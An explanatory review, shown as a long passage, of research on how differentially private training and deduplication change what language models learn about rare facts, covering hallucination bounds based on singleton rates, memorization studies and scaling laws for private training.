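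Without privacy, GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 or ε = 6 it learned none. A version that started from random parameters did worse, and learned nothing at any budget stricter than ε = 1,311. (At ε = 1,311 itself, which offers practically no protection, the paper gives the ordinary GPT-2's threshold as 30 repetitions in one place and 7 in another.)

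The invented facts made up the whole training set, which had only 580 sequences per pass. With batches of about 64, each sequence had an 11% chance of being in any given batch, compared with about 0.004% for VaultGemma. Random sampling therefore gave very little protection, and the noise had to provide nearly all of it. Because of this difference, the experiment doesn't show that a private model trained on the web needs more than 900 exposures to learn a fact.

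At ε = 13, the noise-batch ratio was about 0.011, roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. Noise is added to every trained parameter, so its total length also depends on the number of parameters. If the researchers used the smallest GPT-2, which has about 85 million parameters outside the embeddings they froze, the noise in each update was about 100 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. In VaultGemma, the noise is about 4% of that maximum gradient length.

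A fact repeated 60 times was also a tenth of all the training data. When a model can't learn something that common, it is probably learning very little of anything, so the result shows hardly anything about rare facts. On the other hand, the training data contained no other text besides these facts. On the web, 900 mentions would be scattered among trillions of tokens, with long gaps in which the model could forget them. The threshold for a large private model could therefore be higher or lower than in this experiment. Only the general pattern that stricter privacy budgets require more repetition is likely to carry over.

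Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a similar experiment in a more realistic setting. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to this data, each in a short passage that appeared between 1 and 50 times. After three passes through the data, they gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether it produced the rest.

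At ε = 5, none of the four models recovered any of the items, even those that had appeared 50 times. Sampling ten answers for each item, instead of taking the most likely one, made no difference. Without privacy, Gemma 2 2B recovered 47% of the items that appeared 5 times and 88% of those that appeared 10 times. VaultGemma learned the slowest without privacy, but recovered 46% of the items that appeared 50 times.

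This is good for privacy, but the model would probably also have failed to learn a public fact that appeared in 50 similar passages. Clipping explains only part of this failure. When Noor and colleagues clipped the gradients but added no noise, Gemma 2 2B still recovered 41% of the items that appeared 10 times.

Some of the private models did poorly on every task, which makes their failure to recall an address less informative. VaultGemma's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among three options. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell much less, from 87% to 74% on that task and from 90% to 83% on sorting news. It kept most of its ordinary ability but recalled none of the details, which is the best evidence here that private training can reduce recall of rare items far more than it reduces average performance.

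Noor and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate with and without privacy, which avoids the main problem with the GPT-J experiment. But their batches of 64 are small for private training, so a better-tuned private model might have done better at the ordinary tasks and also learned some of the details.

### Results from medical text

Hospitals have strong reasons to train privately because their records are sensitive and useful. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds more of the right codes and falls when it adds wrong ones. The model scored 0.52 without privacy, compared with 0.30 under DP-SGD at ε = 6 and 0.26 at ε = 2.

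An indirect method did slightly better at ε = 6, with 0.33. It first trained two larger models privately on the real notes. One then wrote artificial notes, and the other scored them for each diagnosis. The final model learned only from the artificial notes and their scores. Training on artificial notes without the scores gave 0.22.

The private models generally did worse on less common codes. At ε = 6, DP-SGD lowered F1 only from 0.78 to 0.66 on coronary atherosclerosis, a diagnosis with about 11,000 examples. But Dufour and Duncan included only the 50 most common codes, and the ten whose scores they report separately each had more than 5,000 examples, so the test did not cover rare diseases. Assigning a code to a note also differs from recalling a fact, because the evidence is usually in the note.

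Fine-tuning can reduce a model's accuracy even without privacy, so a comparison with the original model alone can't show how much of a drop privacy caused. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compared private and ordinary fine-tuning on the same medical text and found that most of the drop in medical question answering came from the fine-tuning itself, with privacy adding to it. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning of a Gemma model lowered its accuracy by 70% on science questions (SciQ), 10% on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and 30% on HellaSwag. These drops seem to contradict the finding that GPT-J's existing knowledge survived, but fine-tuning itself may have caused much of the damage.

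### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures how a large privately pretrained model's accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in its training data. VaultGemma's TriviaQA score combines facts that appear on a handful of pages with facts that appear on hundreds of thousands. Its 72% loss could come mostly from facts with dozens of mentions, as the exposure curves for non-private models suggest, or it could extend to facts with thousands of mentions.

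The closest evidence comes from different tasks. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) tested private methods for answering questions from a collection of medical documents. At ε = 10, accuracy rose with the number of documents about a disease, and the methods failed on diseases with 30 documents or fewer. That system looks up text instead of recalling it, so the 30-document threshold doesn't apply to pretraining. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) proves that private training harms accuracy on rare examples more than on the data as a whole, but only for two-layer networks, which are far simpler than language models.

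Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing models by grouping TriviaQA questions by how often the relevant facts appear in a public corpus, then comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B in each group. A public corpus could be used because facts that are rare in one web corpus tend to be rare in others. The two models' difference in size would still confound the comparison.

Such a test would still miss singleton facts. Trivia questions and Wikipedia articles are mostly about subjects that several pages mention, so they are unlikely to include a chemist whose birthplace appears only in a department history. VaultGemma also provides only one point of comparison, at one billion parameters and ε = 2. Measuring how much accuracy a looser privacy guarantee would restore, or whether the accuracy loss shrinks as private models grow, would require models at other sizes and privacy budgets.

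## Why do privately trained models state falsehoods instead of leaving facts out?

Private training barely reduced the number of claims the GPT-J models made, even though a model could write less about a topic it failed to learn. On the AI topics, the private models made 10.6 claims per text at ε = 16 and 10.2 at ε = 8, compared with 11.1 without privacy, and a larger share of the private models' claims were wrong.

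Privately trained models likely state falsehoods because private training removes rare details but not common patterns. Nearly every biography gives a birthplace, so a private model easily learns that a town follows "was born in", even if it never learns where a particular chemist was born. Leaving the fact out is also a pattern, but ordinary text has few examples of it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that training text rarely contains retractions such as "actually never mind, I have no idea".

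Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not prevent false answers either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, this instruction when asking for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain conditions, a model that matches its training text well must produce false statements at a predictable rate, even if the text contains no errors. Their theorem helps explain why models state falsehoods when private training removes facts, though it isn't about privacy.

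### Estimating what the data left out

If a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once, the next birthday statement from the same sources has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. This estimate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

It works because the next statement should be new about as often as a randomly chosen statement is new relative to the rest of the corpus. If one statement is removed, the other 999 lack its birthday exactly when that birthday appears only once in the full corpus. This is true of 200 of the 1,000 statements, so the next statement should be new about 20% of the time.

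This 20% is the *singleton rate*. It is a share of statements, not people, so if Einstein's birthday accounts for 50 of the 1,000 statements, it counts 50 times toward the total.

### From missing facts to false ones

Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. By Kalai and Vempala's definition, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that probability, on average. Since unseen birthdays make up about 20% of the birthday statements in real text, a calibrated model has to give them about 20% of its probability. But it can't tell which unseen birthdays are true, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

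Written out, the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3r}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}} .$$

Here n is the number of training statements and r is the ratio of true statements to false ones. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − η. The last term is small for large datasets, but the second-to-last can be large. For birthdays, r is 1/364, so at 99% certainty (η = 0.01) the second-to-last term is 82 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. The bound is more useful for facts with many more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

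The proof assumes that every training document is true and states at most one fact, and that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training data gives no reason to prefer one unseen statement to another. The theorem doesn't imply errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala think that most books and articles are mentioned many times, so models that invent references must do so for some other reason, such as limited capacity.

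No general proof could give a much higher minimum rate of false statements. Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial model that usually repeats training facts and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the singleton rate.

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so it could be weaker for a private model if noise distorts the model's probabilities. But Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data is true, the hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate. They prove that the hallucination rate is also unlikely to be much lower, whether or not the model is calibrated, when true statements are rare and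 unseen statements look equally plausible. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements gives most of it to false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a few has no basis for choosing them, so those will almost certainly be false too.

Without an extra assumption about how often unseen statements occur, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination becomes vacuous as the corpus grows, so enough data might eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that still produces statements outside its training data.

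They also tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the previous few words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that a human and four language models judged not to be reviews. This is a weak test because a sentence can look like a customer review and still be false.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extend it to questions, and to models that can answer "I don't know", by comparing two tasks. One is to generate statements. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, when half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/F, where F is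 the number of possible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{judging error} - \frac{V}{F} - \text{miscalibration} .$$

The proof starts from the fact that twice the judging error equals the share of true statements that the judge rejects plus the share of falsehoods that it accepts. Each accepted falsehood has more than 1/F of the model's probability, so the accepted share is smaller than the model's chance of generating one of them. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as real text does. Nearly all of this probability must belong to falsehoods, since the rejected true statements are few and get at most 1/F each. Apart from the two corrections, the two shares therefore add up to at most the model's total probability of generating a falsehood.

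For arbitrary facts, this approach again gives a minimum error rate based on the singleton rate, with much smaller corrections than before. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, a calibrated base model (one with no training after pretraining) should be wrong about birthdays roughly 20% of the time or more. With 100 million training examples, the exact minimum is about 18%, with 99% certainty.

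"I don't know" never counts as an error in this theorem, but it doesn't help a calibrated model, because the training text answered these questions and the model has to answer about as often as the text did. A system that looked up answers in a table and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Later training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4, and teach it to decline to answer. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues did not try this with their private GPT-J models, which they trained only to write articles from titles.

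### Facts that the noise hides

None of these theorems shows that privacy makes hallucination worse. The singleton rate is a property of the data, so adding noise during training doesn't change it. Applying the argument to private training requires an inference that hasn't been proven. If 30 sequences state a fact but the noise hides their combined signal, the model is in nearly the same position as if it had never seen the fact, so the fact should be counted as unseen.

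Turing's method can estimate how large this group becomes. If a model misses every fact with k mentions or fewer, the chance that a new statement concerns a fact the model lacks is about equal to the share of training statements whose fact has at most k + 1 mentions. This is because removing one statement from the corpus, as before, leaves its fact with at most k mentions exactly when the fact had at most k + 1 to begin with. When k = 0, this share is the singleton rate.

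The table applies this to the Zipf distribution from Feldman's calculation, with 50,000 facts and 50,000 training statements.

| Facts that the model misses | Chance that a new statement concerns one |
|---|---|
| Only those it never saw | 17% |
| Those with up to 8 mentions | 40% |
| Those with up to 48 mentions | 55% |
| Those with up to 480 mentions | 75% |

Lu and Zhang's small non-private models began to learn facts at about eight mentions, and the figures of 48 and 480 for VaultGemma are rough estimates from its published noise settings. On these assumptions, privacy would add 15 to 35 percentage points to an already large share. Only the direction of the effect is likely to hold, because real corpora have different distributions and models learn facts gradually.

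A model that hasn't learned a fact states a falsehood only if it says something about that fact. When a privately trained model writes freely, it can keep to common facts, so its hallucination rate need not rise. But if someone asks where a little-known chemist was born, the model can avoid the missing fact only by declining to answer.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which generate each item based only on the previous one, on film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have come close to 100%, but these models became less calibrated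 as singletons increased, and the bound allows a lower hallucination rate when calibration is worse.

They then fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and again found more hallucination when more of the facts were singletons. Repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, a Google model. In two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of VaultGemma and GPT-J, repetition early in training reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, and repetition late in training increased it.

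Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction to a shift in confidence. Repetition concentrates the model's probability on a few well-learned facts, so it less often produces uncertain statements, where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. This makes the model's output more accurate without teaching it new facts. Their hallucination test used freely generated text, so a model can do well on it by repeating a few true statements. When they asked T5-Small for specific details, its error rate stayed about the same after the repetition, while the error rate of the model trained without repetition kept falling. Repetition would do little for someone asking about an obscure chemist, unless the chemist's biography was among those repeated.

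Repetition also weakens the privacy guarantee, so a developer could safely repeat only facts already known to be public.

Ramesh and colleagues used a similar bigram model to compare repetition with privacy noise. Each invented fact linked a person, a food and a place. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations as true and trained the model on 200 samples of these. Repeating some of the training facts ten times reduced hallucination modestly and unevenly. Hallucination rose when they added noise to the model's counts of which item follows which, and rose further with more noise.

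The noise in this test has an unusually direct effect because it is added to the model's counts of how often each food follows each person. There are 1,000 person-food pairs but only 200 training samples, so at least 800 pairs have a count of zero. The noise makes about half of these counts positive, and the method resets negative counts to zero. At ε = 1, the false counts would add up to about 1,200 or more on average, compared with 200 real ones, so the model would mostly generate pairs it never saw. DP-SGD does not discard the negative half of the noise, so the test shows how privacy noise can cause hallucination but not that it does so in a large model.

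### Flatter probabilities or a different order?

Ramesh and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-J by measuring how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They counted the tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability and calculated the effective vocabulary size, e^H, where H is the entropy of the prediction. A model that divides its probability equally among five tokens has an effective vocabulary of five. Both measures were higher in the private models, and higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

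The private models' predictions were also flatter on familiar articles, but the models were about as accurate there as the non-private model. Flattening therefore isn't enough to cause false statements. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that false statements depend on whether the noise also changes the order of the candidates.

Suppose the non-private model gives "Drammen", the right answer, a probability of 40% and "Bergen" 20%, and private training changes these to 25% and 18%. Drammen is still more likely, so a developer can make the model favor it more strongly by lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, the private model would output Drammen about three times as often as Bergen, and near zero it would almost never output Bergen. But if private training made Bergen more likely than Drammen, lowering the temperature would make the wrong answer more common.

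As evidence that private training changes the order of tokens by probability, the paper compares the sets of tokens that cover 90% of the probability in the private and non-private models. The overlap, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.71 on familiar articles and 0.62 on new ones at ε = 16, and almost the same at ε = 8. The paper concludes that private training preserves the order on familiar articles but changes it on new ones.

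This measure can't establish that, because it ignores order within the sets. It also falls when one set is larger than the other. If both models ranked every token identically but the private model's set were 1.6 times as large, the overlap would be about 0.62. The non-private model had also learned more from the new articles, so the two models should differ more on those articles even if noise only prevented learning. Ramesh and colleagues do not report how often the correct token stayed in first place, which would be a more direct test.

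The results at different temperatures are better evidence against flattening as the main cause. If flattening were the main cause, the gap in accuracy between the private and non-private models should shrink at low temperatures. With one automatic checker, the gap on science articles at ε = 8 stayed at about 3 points at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.0. Flattening alone could explain this only if private training had about the same effect as tripling the temperature. With the DeepSeek-based checker, the gap disappeared at higher temperatures, the opposite of what flattening would cause.

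Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models often repeated the same false claims. They had each model write several texts per topic and counted a claim as recurring if it appeared in at least two. On science topics, 28% of the ε = 8 model's unsupported claims recurred, compared with 23% for the non-private model. For example, the ε = 16 model repeatedly stated that thymus tissue for a human treatment came from donor pigs, which the source article did not support. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign that DP systematically shifts the model toward particular errors.

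The study's own control suggests a simpler explanation. The model fine-tuned only on familiar articles repeated 27% of its unsupported claims on science. Its ratio of recurring supported claims to recurring unsupported ones was 0.89 on science and 0.35 on AI, nearly the same as the ε = 8 model's 0.88 and 0.34. The non-private model trained on the new articles reached 1.26 on science and 0.49 on AI. By this measure, the ε = 8 model made errors much like those of a model that had never seen the facts, as expected if noise hid those facts during training.

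The match doesn't prove that noise was the cause, because the private models also received far fewer updates than the non-private one, which could have kept them from learning the articles even without noise. The researchers also didn't change the flatness or order of GPT-J's predictions during training to see whether hallucination followed, so in the large model both are only known to correlate with hallucination.

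## Does removing duplicate text also cost knowledge?

Unlike differential privacy, deduplication changes only the training data, not how the model learns from it. Whether this reduces the model's knowledge depends on how often repeated mentions of a fact are copies of the same text.

### How the deletion works

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that are still common. One of them, exact-substring removal, finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes it from one of them. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the method joins the corpus into one string and sorts all its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from any position to the end. Sorting puts suffixes that start with the same text next to each other, so a single pass comparing each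 entry with the next finds every repeat. For example, the sorted suffixes of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and the repeated string "ana" begins two neighboring entries.

Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents. It splits each one into overlapping five-word sequences and divides the number that two documents share by the number that occur in either. Computing this similarity, s, for every pair would again be too slow, so a technique called MinHash estimates it from a short numerical signature of each document. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the probability of flagging a pair is

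$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450} .$$

If a closer comparison confirms the match, the two documents join a cluster, and only one document per cluster stays in the data.

Suppose a newspaper prints a 200-word obituary of a chemist, which contains 196 five-word sequences. If a website reprints it with one word changed, the two versions share 191 sequences out of 201, so s is 0.95 and the method is almost certain to flag them. If the site changes ten scattered words instead, s falls to 0.59 and the chance of a match drops to about 1%. Exact-substring removal would probably miss this version too, because the unchanged stretches are fewer than 20 words long.

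### Copies of a passage and statements of a fact

Suppose that three sites reprint the obituary word for word, and that an alumni magazine publishes its own notice. All five documents give the chemist's birthplace, but deduplication leaves only two, one copy of the obituary and the alumni notice. If five people had each written their own notice, deduplication would have left all five. Lee and colleagues designed the exact method around this difference, observing that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copies the other or both quote the same source.

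Differential privacy treats these cases differently:

| In the training data | Deduplication | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| One page states the fact | Leaves it alone | Strictly limits what the model learns from it |
| 100 identical pages state it | Keeps one | Protects it much less, because the copies add up |
| 100 independently written pages state it | Keeps all of them | Protects it much less, as with copies |
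| 100 pages use one template, each with a different fact | May keep only one page | Lets the model learn the template but limits each fact |

Deduplication gives no formal privacy guarantee. If a phone number appears in a single forum post, it stays in the data and the model can learn it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how much better models predict an example when it is in their training data, which is close to Feldman's definition of memorization. Removing near-duplicates left the most memorized examples mostly unaffected. The filter removed only about 3% of the data, but even a stricter one couldn't protect a text that has no copies.

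Deduplication and private training can work together. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) argues that private training still needs deduplication because private training protects text less well when it is duplicated in the data.

### How much it reduces copying

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, a web corpus, with and without deduplication, and generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. Near-duplicate removal reduced this to 0.19% and exact-substring removal to 0.14%, so the usual summary of "ten times less" is fair. After a second pass, near-duplicate removal reduced copying only about sixfold.

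Copying falls this much because it grows faster than the number of copies. Kandpal and colleagues found that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. That figure would fit copying that grows as the cube of the number of copies, in which case deleting half the copies of a passage would make the model produce it an eighth as often. Kandpal and colleagues also counted the distinct 400-character training passages in a million texts from each of two models trained by Lee and colleagues. They found 1.43 million from the model trained without deduplication and 68,000 from the one trained with it.

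They also tested whether an attacker could tell which generated passages came from the training data. Overall, the tests did little better than chance on passages that occurred only once in that data. But when the best test was set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 passages that weren't in the training data, it still identified about 10% of these single-occurrence passages.

A harsher test is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it can complete the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used this test and found a log-linear relation, in which each doubling of the number of copies adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages a model can complete. Kandpal and colleagues found steeper growth, but they measured how often a model produces a passage unprompted, so the two results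 don't contradict each other.

Deduplication also helped less on this test. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, it reduced the share the model could complete from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages that occurred more than about 100 times, it did not help. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filters missed some copies of these passages.

Keeping only one copy of a passage should nearly always be enough to stop models with up to 8 billion parameters from copying it verbatim at length. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models up to that size on 83 billion tokens of text, which included book passages repeated between 1 and 128 times. None of the models could correctly continue a passage for 50 tokens if it had occurred fewer than eight times. When passages occurred 128 times, the largest model reproduced 8,000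 tokens without an error for 248 of 500 passages.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Pythia models memorized only slightly less when trained on deduplicated text. The models trained on deduplicated text went through that smaller dataset one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled copying, whether a passage appeared once or many times in the data.

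### Near copies that the filters miss

A copy of a passage with a few words changed can still help a model memorize the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, call such copies fuzzy duplicates. They added invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them to the training data of four small models, and tested how easily an attacker could tell that the original had been included. They expressed the effect of each altered version as a fraction of an exact copy's effect.

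| Altered version | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The models mostly memorized wording rather than meaning. A version of the text with 15% of its tokens replaced at random, which badly distorts the meaning, still contributed 0.43 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases did.

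Shilov and colleagues then looked for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus from which document-level deduplication had already removed about half the text. They picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. They estimated that the average passage had another 4,000 versions within 14 edits. Removing exact 50-token repeats would still leave about 2,500 versions at a distance of 20 edits. These passages were chosen because they were common, so the numbers don't describe typical text.

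These results are encouraging for factual knowledge. Paraphrases do little to help a model recite a passage, but in the experiments with invented biographies, a model needed training on varied wording to answer questions about a person. Deduplication therefore mainly removes the repetition that causes copying and leaves the varied wording that teaches usable facts.

Pages built from a template are an exception. Shilov and colleagues cite, for example, a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which are nearly identical except for the name and a few details. The repeated wording helps a model memorize the template, but each commune's details may appear in only one article. A filter strict enough to catch these articles would delete the details along with the template.

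The difference between copies and independent statements may also shrink as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' gradients on a document and on its translation. In weak models, these gradients were often no more alike than gradients from unrelated English documents, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike. Kazdan and colleagues see this as a problem because a capable model learns little new from a document that repeats another's meaning.

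Rare facts could benefit if a mention in one language reinforced the same fact in another. But developers might respond by deleting documents with the same meaning, which Shilov and colleagues note other researchers have already proposed. Deduplication would then also remove independent statements of a fact, and would start to limit which facts a model learns by how often they appear, much as differential privacy does.

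### What repetition does to overall performance

Developers also deduplicate because repeated text wastes computation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only how many times each document was repeated. Loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repetitions. For the largest model, loss peaked when about 4.5 million tokens were repeated about 155 times. That model did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation, although the repeats had used only 10%.

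The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 for the smallest model. Extending the fitted trend to a billion parameters gives about 50. That is within the range where non-private models learn most of their rare facts, so deliberately repeating chosen facts, as Miao and Kearns did, could harm the model if the repeats took up much of the training budget. But the trend comes from much smaller models, and Chudnovsky and colleagues measured average loss, which is weak evidence about rare facts.

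Removing every copy isn't always best either. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages and tested each processing step by training models in nine of them. Deduplication generally improved benchmark scores but made little or no difference in some languages. They report that FineWeb, the earlier English corpus, was deduplicated separately within each snapshot of the web, on the grounds that removing more copies can harm a model by giving unique but low-quality pages a larger share of the data.

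Penedo and colleagues removed all duplicates but recorded how many copies each document originally had, then put some copies back, which they call *rehydration*. They decided which documents to repeat by checking how often documents with a given number of copies failed their quality filters. In French, pages with no copies and pages with a great many failed most often. They included documents ten times in the training data if their copy count had the lowest failure rate, and once if it had an above-average failure rate. This generally improved scores further, including in languages where deduplication had made little difference.

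Rehydration restores a model's repeated exposure to facts on moderately copied pages, but a page like the department history then makes up a smaller share of the data. It also reduces privacy. If a developer used a page ten times under VaultGemma's privacy budget, the group rule would raise the ε for that page from 2 to 20, a far weaker guarantee.

### Does it harm rare facts?

Deduplication can help with rare facts by freeing training steps for other text. Exact-substring removal deleted 7% of the tokens in C4. If a developer trained for just as long by repeating the remaining text, each page would get about 8% more exposures. With a corpus like SlimPajama, where half the text was redundant, each page would get twice as many. A fact found on only one page would then go from one exposure to two, which is still too few for most small models. A fact on 20 independently written pages would go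 from 20 exposures to 40, a range in which recall rises steeply.

Deduplication can greatly reduce a model's exposure to a fact that appears often only because the same text was copied. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in news datasets are the same article on several sites. If 60 sites carry the only report of some event, deduplication can turn 60 exposures into one. The loss of usable knowledge is probably smaller than that drop suggests, because a model trained on only one wording of a fact often can't answer questions about the fact anyway.

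There is some evidence that models lose something when duplicates are removed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that small models trained on deduplicated C4 had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text. Lee and colleagues traced such a loss to test documents that had near-duplicates in the original training data. On unique text, their deduplicated models did about as well as the others. The higher loss could reflect weaker recall of facts, but also of advertising copy. The most repeated passage Lee and colleagues describe is a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations, which appears more than 61,000 times in C4.

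Near-duplicate removal can also delete a fact altogether. The "duplicates" that Lee and colleagues show include two Wikipedia pages about different categories of the same award and two advertisements for different flights. The method flagged 0.39% of 2.9 million English Wikipedia pages, or about 11,000. Most of the duplicates they saw there were automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports games. If such a page is the only one that gives a score, deleting it removes the score from the training data. Lee and colleagues also point out that exact-substring removal may delete the name of a source and leave the content, because attributions often recur across documents.

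Deduplication is probably harmless or slightly helpful for most rare facts, because it doesn't remove distinctive pages that nobody has copied. The likely losses are facts known mainly through copies and facts on templated pages. None of these studies compared factual recall before and after deduplication, although Lee and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues both warned that it might hurt question answering from memory. The *FineWeb2* benchmarks include general knowledge, but the main comparison averages those scores with scores for reading comprehension, language understanding and common sense.

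Researchers could run the test on existing pairs of models, such as those Lee and colleagues trained on C4. For each fact, they would need to count copies separately from independently written statements. If the argument here is right, the deduplicated model should do worse than its counterpart on facts that appear mostly in copies, and at least as well on facts with many independently written statements.

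## Can more data, public pretraining or narrower protection reduce the cost?

Deduplication preserves most rare facts, but it provides no privacy guarantee for a phone number that appears only once. A developer who wants that guarantee can try to reduce how much rare knowledge the model loses through private training, or can apply private training to only part of the text.

### Scaling laws for private training

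A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for private training. They trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, with 4 million to 778 million parameters. They trained each size without noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the previous one. They recorded the loss throughout 128,000 training steps, then smoothed and interpolated the results to estimate the loss for any combination of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio within the range they tested.

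The privacy budget affects the predicted loss only through the noise-batch ratio. Standard accounting software calculates the ratio that a given ε requires from the number of records, the batch size and the number of steps, so McKenna and colleagues could compare a vast number of possible training runs without carrying them out. The method assumes that batch size affects the loss only through this ratio, which is not quite right. In a check at moderate and high noise, smaller batches gave a lower loss than larger ones at the same ratio, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

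The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model for the same amount of computation. The reason lies in how the cost of training adds up:

$$C = 6\,M\,B\,S\,T .$$

Private training needs large batches to dilute the noise, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to use a smaller model or fewer training steps. A common rule for non-private training is 20 training tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. Loosening the privacy guarantee doesn't quickly restore the usual ratio. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection, the best ratio behaved more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for non-private training.

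Choosing these settings well can save a lot of computation. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended settings with three plausible alternatives, each using 10¹⁹ operations on 10 million records. The recommended settings did about as well as the best alternative with a fifth of the computation. They needed less than a hundredth of the computation to match the largest of the three models, whose size is close to what non-private scaling laws would suggest.

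Good settings can't make up for too little data, however. For each number of records and each ε, there is a point beyond which more computation hardly lowers the loss. The table gives the estimated loss at that point, in nats.

| Records | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
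| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

With 10 million records and ε = 1, the loss is 3.73, equivalent to giving each missing word a probability of about 2.4%. Raising ε to 4 increases this probability to 6%, and collecting ten times as many records increases it to 10%, if the developer can also pay for the extra computation.

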